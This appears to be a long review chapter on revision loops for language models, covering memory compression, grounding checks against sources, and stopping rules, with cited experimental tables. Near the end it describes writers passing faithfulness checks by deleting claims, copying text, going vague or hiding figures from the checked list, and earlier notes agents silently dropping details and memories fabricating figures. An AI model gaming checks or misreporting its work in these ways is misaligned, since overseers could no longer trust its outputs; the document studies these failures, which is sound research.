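Two experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about what a model does when a summary no longer contains the answer to a question. Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 drug measurements from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then asked it about 20 of them. It answered 40 per cent correctly and, for the other 60 per cent, said that it didn't have the information instead of inventing an answer.

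That result covers only 12 questions that the model could not answer. Even if the model invented answers 22 per cent of the time, it would invent none in a sample of 12 about one time in twenty. The 40 per cent is also surprisingly high. A 3,000-character summary has room for only about 55 of the 2,000 measurements at their original length. In a later test with less compression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none right at compression ratios of five or more.

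Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, looked at memories that keep a conclusion but drop the evidence for it. One problem concerns the cost of seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, which is $46. The experiment has three steps:

1. In the first session, a planted remark puts the pens at $27, and the model concludes that the total is $55.
2. A new session begins with a memory that contains the $55 total but not the prices, or with an empty memory.
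3. The user tells the model that the figure for the pens is wrong and asks it to check.

Without the prices, the model can't work out the total, so it should decline to give one. Kwon also tested a version where the model had to enter its answer in a form that accepted only a number, as many software tools do. The first two columns of figures below show the share of wrong answers, and the last shows the share of answers that repeated the wrong total from memory.

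| Model | Empty memory, free to decline | Wrong total in memory, free to decline | Wrong total in memory, number required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 17% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 85% |

When the memory was empty and the models had to give a number, none ever gave the planted total, though they did produce other numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still refused half the time. When a memory of the same length kept the prices instead of the total, Llama and Grok corrected the mistake in at least 99 per cent of cases.

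The experiments differ mainly in what remains in memory. The $55 is still there and can be given as the answer to the question, whereas a missing drug measurement leaves a gap. Zahn and Chana also allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Their result came from a Claude model, and the Claude models in this part of Kwon's study also declined to answer when they could, so the two sets of results are compatible.

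Kwon planted the errors, which may make them more persuasive than a model's own. In a small test with ten mistakes that Llama had made itself, it repeated none of them. On a different task using real booking conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 marked its answers as unverified but still put the wrong time on the answer line in about half the cases, so software that reads only that line would miss the warning.

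An agent also can't admit that a detail is missing unless it notices. Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual decisions, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three, in a long project conversation. After one round of summarising, 91 per cent of the decisions survived, then 62 per cent after two and 46 per cent after three. Each round also compressed the text more tightly, so the figures don't isolate the effect of repetition. The model didn't report the losses and carried on with ordinary defaults. Zhu and colleagues found that when a task depended on a forgotten detail, such as the name of the user's gym for an email, most failed replies looked complete and only a minority asked the user for the detail.

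### Errors that spread and figures that appear from nowhere

A wrong conclusion in memory can affect everything built on it. In another test by Kwon, models kept a running total of purchases over eight steps, carrying only a short memory from each step to the next. After a planted error in the first step, Llama got an average of 7.3 of the eight totals wrong and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 7.0 wrong. Without it, neither model got any wrong, so for simple sums, at least, carrying the memory from step to step did not create errors by itself.

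Some memory systems add content. Kwon ran three of them on the shopping problems, with Llama writing the memories. Mem0's memories contained an average of 38 numbers that had not appeared in the session. Some were correct calculations, but others were fabricated, including a pen count that reconciled the planted error with the rest of the bill. A running summary of the same sessions added no new numbers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the memories instead, the summary was much more useful, but Mem0 fabricated even more.

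### Summaries that overclaim

A summary may also present a possibility as a finding. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 failed attempts at difficult web research questions in which a second model had summarised the agent's work so far. In two-thirds of them, the summary stated something uncertain as definite. One task was to find a short-lived television series with three particular actors. The summary named "Savannah" as the match, then acknowledged that the research had not identified one of the actors. The researchers looked only at failures, so the results don't show how often successful attempts had the same fault.

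A comparison across 128 questions suggests that such summaries do affect behaviour. The system cleared the agent's history every 12 steps. Some agents then continued with only a summary, and others with nothing from the cleared steps.

| What the agent kept | Answered before the step limit | Accuracy of those early answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3% | 56.0% | 25.0 |
| A summary | 63.7% | 37.4% | 27.7 |
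| The last six steps | 30.9% | 61.0% | 29.3 |
| A summary and the last six steps | 30.8% | 63.3% | 28.1 |

The summary alone slightly improved the overall score, but agents using it committed early to a wrong answer in about 40 per cent of attempts, compared with 13 per cent for agents that kept nothing. Wan and colleagues suspect that errors in the summaries misled the agents. Agents that could also consult their last six steps gave an early wrong answer in only about 11 per cent of attempts.

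## Checking each draft against the original source

A revision loop can use more than its latest draft, just as the agents could look back at their last six steps. The two main remedies are grounding checks, which test the claims in a finished draft against the source or other outside evidence, and anchoring, which keeps the source in the model's input while it writes.

### How a grounding check works

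Most grounding checks follow the same steps:

1. Split the draft into separate claims.
2. Find the passages of evidence most relevant to each claim.
3. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or neither.
4. Leave supported claims alone, correct contradicted ones, and delete the rest unless further evidence turns up.

The source of the evidence matters a lot. Three systems from 2022 and 2023 established the method, but only two used evidence from outside the model.

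*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) checks a draft against passages from the web. A model writes questions that cover the claims in the draft. For each question, the system runs a Google search, divides the top five pages into four-sentence passages and keeps the most relevant one. The model then checks whether the draft and the passage give the same answer, and edits the draft only if they differ. In an example from the prompts, the draft gives 45 minutes as the time between switches in airflow from one of a sleeper's nostrils to the other. An article gives about two hours, so the model changes only that figure.

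Gao and colleagues measured attribution, the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports, and preservation, which is zero if the edits change the text's intent and otherwise falls as more characters change. Attribution alone would be a poor target, because an editor could score 100 per cent by replacing the draft with a copy of any web page. On factual answers by Google's PaLM model, their editor, RARR, raised attribution from 35 to 43 per cent and scored 83 per cent for preservation. An earlier editor, EFEC, raised attribution to 48 per cent but scored only 10 per cent for preservation, partly because it often cut a passage down to one sentence.

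A badly designed check can add unsupported claims to a draft. Without the comparison before each edit, the model revised the draft to fit every passage it found, including irrelevant ones. One draft said that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The search found a general page about non-native species spreading in ships' ballast water, and the model changed the draft to say that ballast water had brought the starfish.

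*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) tests a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that test its facts, answers them without outside evidence and revises the draft. When Llama 65B listed people with a given profession and birthplace, only about 17 per cent of the names were right, but when it answered a separate question about each person, about 70 per cent of its answers were right.

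The method worked better when the model could not see its draft while answering the questions. The table gives FActScore results for biographies.

| Method | Supported facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions and answers in one prompt, with the draft visible | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Each question in its own prompt, without the draft | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| The same, plus an explicit comparison of answers and draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

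In the last version, unsupported facts per biography fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. But the procedure can only recover information the model already has, so it would not help with a private report or last week's sales figures. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also warns that it may confirm wrong answers in specialised fields such as engineering.

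In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested how much outside evidence helps a model correct its answers. Their system answers a question, searches the web for evidence, criticises the answer and corrects it, up to three times. A control version used the same prompt, but the model had to write the evidence itself. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer.

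| Model and questions | First answer | Corrected without search | Corrected with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ambiguous questions | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| ChatGPT, trivia | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| ChatGPT, questions that combine several facts | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), ambiguous questions | 44.2 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), trivia | 67.4 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
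| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), questions that combine several facts | 33.7 | 34.9 | 38.7 |

Search accounted for most of the improvement in every row. Without it, the older model improved on only one of the three sets of questions. These models are long obsolete. A current one would answer more of the questions correctly without search, but no model can supply the contents of a document that was in neither its training data nor its prompt.

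### How often claim checkers are wrong

LLM-AggreFact is the standard test of whether a checker can tell if a document supports a claim. People labelled each of its 29,320 claims, drawn from 11 collections, as supported or unsupported. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) used it to test a product of the same name that their company sells. The product asks models from different providers about each part of a claim, and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree.

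| Checker | False alarms (supported claims rejected) | Misses (unsupported claims accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 18.1% | 22.8% |
| Reader A alone | 10.9% | 33.4% |
| Reader B alone | 11.6% | 33.7% |
| Reader C alone, on a tenth of the claims | 20.3% | 20.5% |

Readers A and B are commercial models built to answer closed questions, and Reader C is a general-purpose frontier model. GauntletScore's average accuracy was 79.5 per cent, about the same as the best single model on the public leaderboard. So the best checkers available in November 2026 still get about one claim in five wrong, with supported and unsupported claims weighted equally.

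False alarms matter more when most of a draft is sound. Suppose a draft makes 100 claims and the source fails to support five of them. At the rates in the table, GauntletScore would catch about four of the five unsupported claims, but it would also flag about 17 of the 95 sound ones. A loop that rewrote every flagged claim would alter about four sound claims for every unsupported one. Reader A would flag only about ten sound claims, but it would miss about one more unsupported claim in every two drafts.

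The rates also vary with the type of text. On summaries of full-length news articles, GauntletScore rejected only 5 per cent of the supported claims, but it missed 24 of the 57 unsupported ones, while Reader A missed 36. Many of these summaries had a single wrong detail in otherwise accurate text, and GauntletScore often caught it by checking one sentence at a time. On claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore rejected 29 per cent of the supported ones, often because it was too strict about fair paraphrases or trivial missing details.

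A loop can act automatically more safely when its checkers agree. When Readers A and B both found a claim supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7 per cent of the time. But this settled only a fifth of the claims, and the system had to send the rest to Reader C, which was slower and more expensive.

A checker can also help a reviser by showing its evidence. *InFi-Check* (2026) links each sentence of a claim to the source sentences that support it, and trains a checker to classify errors as well as detect them, so the reviser knows what to change.

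*Beyond fabrication* (2026) traces numbers in papers by AI research agents back to their evidence. It measures how often the checker wrongly certifies a number and how often people can trace a number that the checker did not certify. Treating every uncertified number as a fabrication would mislabel the ones people can trace. A revision loop should likewise distinguish between claims the source contradicts and claims for which it finds no support.

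### Loops that use a checker

In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) used one program to work out which credit cards suited a customer and a language model to explain the recommendation. With each explanation, the model listed its claims and the evidence, names and numbers behind them. Ordinary code checked these lists, returned any errors to the model for one repair, and deleted claims that still failed.

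The repair raised the share of claims that passed from 19.7 to 28.0 per cent for GPT-4o mini, but only from 52.1 to 54.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A further repair by Sonnet made no clear difference. Sonnet's explanations also became less informative, as the number of passing claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67. The system kept whichever list had fewer failing claims, so the model could do well by making fewer claims.

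After the repair, all of Sonnet's failing claims cited the wrong type of evidence for the kind of claim, and only one also had a number error. The checker also rejected "2400.0" where the evidence had "2400.00". The low pass rates therefore don't mean that half of Sonnet's claims were fabrications.

Repeated checks can help more when the errors are visible in the text. In *LabCompiler* (2026), a system repaired laboratory protocols that contained planted faults. Repeating the cycle of diagnosis, repair and verification improved the score over a single pass by 10.4 points when steps contradicted one another, by 9.1 points when the protocol had a wrong reagent or setting, and by only 1.7 points when a critical step was missing. A missing step leaves no wrong statement to find, just as an omission from a draft leaves no unsupported claim.

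The medical system described earlier introduced errors into its answers by acting on some of its checker's false alarms. A loop could limit these errors by correcting a claim automatically only when it can quote a source passage that contradicts the claim, and sending other flagged claims to a person.

### What one outside check did in the Mirror Loop

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) tested whether a single outside check could restart a loop that had stopped changing. Three small models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reviewed and revised their own answers over ten rounds, in 144 sequences covering arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing. Half of the sequences received no outside information. The other half received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a looked-up fact, and then went back to self-criticism.

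The main measure was the edit distance between each answer and the previous one, as a share of the length. Without a check against the original source, it fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. With the check, it rose from 0.148 in the second round to 0.190 in the fourth, and the answers kept changing afterwards.

This measures novelty rather than truth, so replacing a right figure with a wrong one moves the score as much as correcting a wrong one. A check that confirms a right answer should ideally lead to no change, which would count as a stalled loop. Answers to the arithmetic and coding tasks did not become more accurate in the sequences without a check, so DeVilling has evidence that self-criticism alone achieved little. But the 28 per cent rebound is not evidence that the check improved accuracy.

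The instructions may also have contributed to the rebound, because they barred the models from adding new information except when the check was in effect. The checked sequences therefore differed in what the models were allowed to write as well as in the information they had. The experiment does show that outside information can move a model away from a settled draft, but whether the next draft is better depends on the information and how the model uses it.

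### Why the previous draft is the wrong standard

Even a perfect checker can miss an error if it compares each draft only with the previous one. In this invented example, a short text about a library goes through three rounds of revision.

| Version | Text | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The library lent 44,600 books in 2024. | | |
| Draft 1 | The library lent about 45,000 books in 2024. | Supported | Supported |
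| Draft 2 | The library lent about 50,000 books in 2024. | Supported: 45,000 rounds up to 50,000 | Contradicted: 44,600 rounds down to 40,000 |
| Draft 3 | The library lent about 50,000 books in 2024, or more than 4,000 a month. | Supported: 50,000 / 12 is about 4,170 | Contradicted: 44,600 / 12 is about 3,720 |

When the checker compares each draft only with the previous version, every draft passes. For example, the model rounds a figure in draft 2 that it had already rounded in draft 1, then does correct arithmetic on the wrong total in draft 3. Comparing draft 2 with the source would have caught the problem when only one figure needed correcting.

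*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies errors of this kind in a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the result for consistency without seeing the filings. In the paper's illustration, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a percentage increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply chains, and the reviewer praises the "sound reasoning".

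They planted 346 wrong figures after the first stage. GPT-4o, which also had no access to the filings, flagged 72 per cent of them in the researcher's output but only 51 per cent in the final report. A program that compared the figures with reference data caught more, but its detection rate also fell, from 92 to 67 per cent. By the final report, many of the errors had spread to percentages and explanations that have no direct counterpart in the filings.

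Singh and Pawar then compared checking after every agent with checking once at the end. With repeated checks, 16 per cent of the planted errors survived in the final reports, compared with 58 per cent with the single check and 61 per cent with no check. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the single check could only flag errors, because no agent came after it to fix them, while the earlier checks passed corrections to the next agent. The experiment therefore supports checking early and acting on the result, but it does not show how much each contributed.

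However, in about a third of the cases where a repeated check caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure but did not insert the right one. The reports also scored lower for quality, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 4.4 with the single check.

### Keeping the source in view

A grounding check finds errors after the model has made them, whereas anchoring aims to prevent them. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a simple mathematical reason for keeping the source in view. If each step in a chain preserves a fraction γ of the signal it receives, and no new evidence enters, then after L steps

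remaining signal = γ^L × original signal

If γ is 0.9, 59 per cent of the signal remains after five steps and 35 per cent after ten. A model that rereads the source in every round stays one step away from it. The formula is only a rough guide, because real text does not lose information at a constant rate, and many of the chains described earlier lost most of their detail at the start.

Few experiments have changed only whether the writer can see the source. Liu's relay of text games comes closest. Writing each note from the full record recovered most of the lost points, and the notes were also better. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes included 47 per cent of the rules when it could see the record and 24 per cent when it could not.

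Ou and Lapata tested something similar with book-length summaries. For one novel, they manually checked every claim in summaries that Llama 3.1 70B had written by merging shorter ones.

| What the model received at each merge | Correct claims | Claims that the book contradicts | Claims not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Summaries and passages from the book | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
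| Passages from the book only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

Adding source passages to the summaries helped, but replacing the summaries with passages made the result worse than no anchoring. Summaries based only on passages tended to dwell on minor details such as casual dialogue, and a model may struggle to connect passages from different parts of a book. An intermediate draft can therefore be useful as long as it isn't the only record. This test covered only one novel, but an automatic score based on reference summaries showed the same pattern for books and legal documents.

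On this collection of books, the passages-only method scored slightly higher than summaries with passages (59.7 against 58.5) on AlignScore, a widely used measure of agreement with the source. Text that stays close to selected passages can score well on such a measure even when it gets the story wrong.

Checking each draft against the original source prevents errors that come from losing the source, but a model can still make unsupported claims with the whole source in its prompt. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard by the company Vectara, which measures hallucination when models summarise a document they are given. The rates for the latest models by Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI ranged from 6.5 to 19.2 per cent in October 2026, and none of these models did as well as GPT-4.1 from 2025.

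Checking drafts against the source matters less in some loops. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a strong model passed a message along a chain, with instructions to relay it faithfully. After six steps, readers could recover at least 97 per cent of the facts, whatever format the message was in. Most of the small loss occurred when the model first put the information into that format. The paper concludes that heavy losses require either a weak model or a task that transforms the content. Revision usually transforms the content, so this result is reassuring mainly for loops that copy information from one agent to another.

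### Small repairs, fresh starts and a permanent record

Once a check finds an error, the loop can repair that passage or rewrite the whole text from the source. A repair is less likely to damage text that was already correct. RARR asks the model to identify the words that need changing before it edits them, and rejects very large edits. The edit plans that reduced the damage to research reports have the same purpose, but they rely on the model to follow an instruction, while RARR enforces its limit on the size of edits.

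*Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) compared repairing outdated summaries with writing new ones. A model wrote each summary from the first half of a text, then had to correct it using the whole text. The repair method masked doubtful words and had a model fill the gaps. It was faster and kept more of the original summary, but on StreamSum, one of the two collections, writing a new summary from the full text gave the most faithful results. The new summaries differed from the old ones by 77 and 87 per cent on the two collections, measured by edit distance.

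Whether to correct a draft or write a new one from the source probably depends on how much is wrong. A wrong date needs only a small correction. If later evidence changes the main conclusion, correcting individual words may leave a text that no longer makes sense. A new draft avoids this but can lose sound content from the old one, as happened when GPT-4.1 largely started again on its research reports, so the new draft needs to be checked for missing content.

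Either approach requires the source to still exist. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping an agent's memory in two stores. The first is a permanent record, to which the system adds every event and which it never edits. A model writes summaries into the second, where each is labelled with its origin and the version of the process that produced it. If a summary is wrong or incomplete, the system can discard it and build another from the record.

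Itemised memories limit how much one bad update can destroy, but an overwritten item is still lost unless an earlier copy survives. Jarmak's design removes that risk but requires more storage and rereading the record. The design is an untested recommendation from a review of existing work, although Liu's notes provide experimental support for rebuilding from the record.

### Limits of checking against a source

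A source can be wrong, out of date or about something slightly different. Gao and colleagues therefore use the term "attribution" instead of "correctness". In one of their examples, the model's draft correctly said that a television drama had aired on NBC. The search found a page advertising it on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and the model changed NBC to MeTV.

A search that uses the draft's wording can also favour sources that support the draft. One draft said that California produces the most peaches in the United States. Searching for that sentence found an article that supported it, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina. The same problem could arise in a loop with a fixed source if the system searches a long document using the draft's wording and misses a passage that contradicts the draft.

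When the source is incomplete, a true claim can look unsupported. The stricter standard for revision loops still treats it as unsupported, but a person may prefer to add the missing evidence to the source instead of deleting the claim. RARR mostly left claims alone when it found no evidence about them. This keeps facts that are too obvious for anyone to write down, but it also keeps some fabricated claims.

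Claims that require inference are harder to check and to repair. In one of RARR's examples, a draft says that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand, so he needs only one hand to count to five. The system found that he has four fingers and corrected the number. Each edit agreed with the evidence, but the system kept the conclusion, which no longer followed. After correcting a claim, a loop needs to check whatever depends on it. This is easier if the system records which claims each calculation or conclusion relies on.

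A checker may also share the writer's errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model that wrote the draft answer checking questions without seeing it, but the model would still repeat any mistake that came from its training. They also got worse results from yes-or-no questions than from open ones, and in their examples ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained. Using models from different companies should help, unless they all make the same mistakes. Comparing the draft's names and figures with the source in ordinary code avoids shared errors, though the code can reject a correct number because it is formatted differently.

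Finally, a writer that revises until it passes a check may learn to pass without becoming more accurate. This can happen within a single loop, when the model sees the checker's complaints, or during training that rewards a high score. In *RLDE* (2026), for example, an editor trained to make documents easier to read cut them to 55 per cent of their length when there was no penalty for losing meaning. With penalties for lost meaning and changes in length, the texts kept 97 per cent of their length and, by the system's own measure, 93 per cent of their meaning.

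A writer can use similar shortcuts to pass faithfulness checks, such as deleting difficult claims, copying sentences from the source or making statements too vague to contradict. In Gupta's system, the writer could also include a figure in the explanation but omit it from the list that the code checks. Counting how many of the source's important facts remain would reveal deletions, and extracting claims from the explanation itself would catch unlisted figures. Vague statements and dropped hedges can still pass, so an instruction to keep the source's level of certainty is useful even when every draft is checked.

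## When to stop revising

Each round of revision can fix errors and introduce new ones, even when the loop checks drafts against the source. Whether another round is worthwhile depends on how often revision does each.

### The two-rate model

The simplest case is a set of questions with right and wrong answers. Let p be the share of answers that are right before a round. The correction rate c is the chance that the round repairs a wrong answer, and the corruption rate g is the chance that it spoils a right one. After the round, the right answers consist of those that survived and those that the model repaired:

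next p = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)c

The share stops changing when repairs and losses balance, so (1 − p)c = pg. Solving for p gives

limit = c / (c + g)

Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − c − g, so

p after t rounds = limit + (1 − c − g)^t × (starting p − limit)

Suppose c is 0.20 and g is 0.05. The limit is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance.

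| Rounds | Starting at 60% right | Starting at 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 78.9% | 80.6% |

Good first drafts are riskier to revise because they have fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose. If 60 of 100 answers start out right, the first round of revision fixes 8 of the 40 wrong ones and spoils 3 of the right ones. If 90 start out right, it fixes only 2 and spoils an average of 4.5, even though the model revises equally well in both cases.

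A round of revision improves accuracy only if c/g, the ratio of the correction rate to the corruption rate, is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are already right. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this threshold rises steeply with accuracy. When 75 per cent of answers are right, the correction rate must be more than 3 times the corruption rate, and when 95 per cent are right, more than 19 times. At 95 per cent, a model that spoils more than about 5.3 per cent of right answers will lower accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

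If the rates stay constant and add up to less than 1, every round moves accuracy in the same direction. If the first round lowers accuracy on average, it is best not to revise at all. If it raises accuracy, later rounds also help, though by less each time, and the only reason to stop is to save time and compute. If accuracy rises for two rounds and then falls, the rates must have changed.

### How well the model fits

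In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated both rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. They tested this on eight models and eight question sets, including maths, code and general knowledge. Measured accuracy followed the predictions closely and approached the limit without passing it. When they set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy at levels from 0 to 100 per cent, its accuracy always ended up at about the same value.

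Yang and colleagues also tested a perfect checker, which stopped the revision as soon as an answer was right. This makes g zero, so the limit becomes 100 per cent, and accuracy moved towards it. With c at 0.20, a system starting at 60 per cent would reach 87 per cent after five rounds. However, they compared the curves by eye, used models that are now old, and showed the model only its last answer, a setup that fits the theory's assumptions.

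Rates from one set of problems may not apply to another. Reitich had one model solve arithmetic problems again after reading another model's solution. Rates from two batches of problems predicted Mistral's accuracy on a third to within one percentage point on average. When the third batch contained only problems of the same complexity level, the average error grew to 7 points. Estimating separate rates for each level roughly halved that error.

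The results also depended on which model supplied the solutions. With Llama 3.2's solutions in the prompt, Mistral repaired 263 of 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of 173 right ones. With Mistral's solutions, Llama repaired 32 of 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent. A model's repair and spoiling rates are specific to the task and the information it is given.

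Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently derived the same break-even rule. They tested seven models on maths and commonsense questions, and only those that spoiled fewer than 0.5 per cent of right answers avoided losing accuracy. o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 was one of the models that got worse. Such a low threshold makes sense for accurate models, because at 95 per cent accuracy, a model that spoils 0.5 per cent of its right answers has to repair 9.5 per cent of its wrong ones to break even.

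Instructing GPT-4o mini to verify its answer before revising it reduced its corruption rate from 2 per cent to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The instruction prevented the damage but hardly improved the model's ability to fix errors.

Measuring how often revision makes right answers wrong and how often it corrects wrong ones requires tracking each answer, because overall accuracy shows only the net change. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after revision. As Reitich notes, the model could have changed eight right answers to wrong ones and corrected none, or changed 17 and corrected all nine of its original errors.

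Two recent studies did this for single revisions without outside evidence. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models, and the table includes four of the results on school maths and yes-or-no reading questions. The results on logic formulas and multiple-choice reasoning come from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*

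| Model and task | Right before | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Right after | Limit if the rates stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school maths | 79.5% | 48% | 4% | 86.1% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 88.2% | 87% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, reading questions | 85.8% | 21% | 1% | 87.6% | 94% |
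| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% | 34% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one made a much larger share of its right answers wrong, but still gained 25.5 points because it started with few right answers. The larger one started above its limit and lost about a point.

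How often Claude changed correct answers to wrong ones depended heavily on the task. It did so for more than a third of its correct answers on the multiple-choice questions, but for none on the logic problems. Those problems asked for true or false values that satisfy a formula, so Claude could check an answer by substituting the values.

### Deciding whether to accept a revision

Zhang found that accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. In a test of 11 models and five wordings of the request to revise, every wording lowered average accuracy on the reading questions. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while requests that pushed the model to change its answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

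One alternative is to decide case by case whether to revise. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help, using signals such as the model's confidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under three policies.

| Model and task | Keep the first answer | Always revise | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, reading questions | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
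| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, causal reasoning | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, school maths | 21.7 | 20.9 | 20.9 |

The gate was useful when it separated helpful revisions from harmful ones, as with Qwen2.5 on reading. With Qwen3-Coder, however, it missed a gain of almost 28 points. Even when the system chose one of the three policies for each model and task, accuracy was lower than that of the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations. The gains from gating are provisional because the surviving records do not show whether all the test questions were separate from those used to tune the gates.

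Another approach is to keep the old answer unless the model can name a specific error. One of Zhang's maths prompts did this, and the software also kept the old answer when the model's verdict was unclear. Under this rule, OLMo 3 7B spoiled none of its 533 right answers but also repaired none of its wrong ones. A low corruption rate is therefore not enough to make revision worthwhile.

### The same idea for open-ended text

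A report or summary is rarely just right or wrong, but a similar calculation can illustrate what happens to its unsupported claims. Suppose each round removes a share r of the unsupported claims already present and adds a new ones. If U is the number of unsupported claims, then

next U = (1 − r)U + a

The number of unsupported claims, U, stops changing when each round removes as many as it adds (rU = a), so it tends towards a/r. If each round removes a quarter of the unsupported claims and adds two, the limit is 2 / 0.25 = 8. A draft that starts with 20 improves, going to 17, then 14.75, and on down towards 8, but one that starts with none gets worse, going to 2, then 3.5, and on up towards 8.

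The two main remedies are keeping the source in view, which should reduce a because the model has less need to guess, and adding a grounding check, which should increase r. In this example, halving a or doubling r would lower the limit from 8 to 4. If nothing is removed, r is zero and the number of unsupported claims grows by a every round. In a loop that only polishes, a may be close to zero, so further rounds would do little harm.

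These numbers are invented, and real values of a and r would depend on the text, the model and the instruction. The formula weights every unsupported claim equally and doesn't account for sound claims that the loop deletes.

### What these models leave out

Both formulas describe averages, so they can hide rare large failures like those in the document-editing experiments. A user with one important document needs to know the chance of such a failure as well as the average loss.

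The rates can also change because some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose a model has 40 wrong answers. It can never fix 20 of them, and has a 40 per cent chance of fixing each of the others in any round. Ignoring any correct answers it spoils, it repairs 8 of the 40 in the first round, or 20 per cent. In the second, it repairs about 5 of the remaining 32, or 15 per cent, and by the third the rate is down to 11 per cent. A prediction based on the first round would overestimate how many errors the model fixes later.

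*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) found large differences of this kind in programming. GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had up to ten attempts to repair their own programs. They were 36 times as likely to fix a failed program if at least one of the same model's other first attempts at the task had passed. Over half of the total improvement came from the first repair.

Good and bad first drafts are also harder to compare when they come from different models. If Li is right that stronger models are left with harder errors, stronger models may correct a smaller share of their wrong answers when they revise. They may also spoil a smaller share of their correct ones, so the net effect needs to be measured.

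Corruption can increase in later rounds too. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models failed to recognise right answers and changed them to wrong ones after several rounds of self-correction. Rahmani and colleagues found that accuracy often went up and down instead of settling, for example when a model fixed one mistake in the first round and made a different one in the third.

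### Comparing stopping rules

The practical rules differ in what they can detect. The last one in the table is for choosing which draft to return, so it can be combined with any of the others.

| Rule | What the loop does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | Stops after a set number | Ignores the quality of the draft |
| Small edits | Stops when drafts barely change | A stable draft may be wrong |
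| Judge's score | Stops when a judge no longer prefers the new draft | The judge may be wrong |
| No new evidence | Stops when the next round would have no new information | May miss errors that the model could find unaided |
| No failed check | Stops when the draft passes every check | Checks can be faulty or incomplete |
| Best earlier draft | Returns the highest-scoring draft, not the last | Needs a reliable score |

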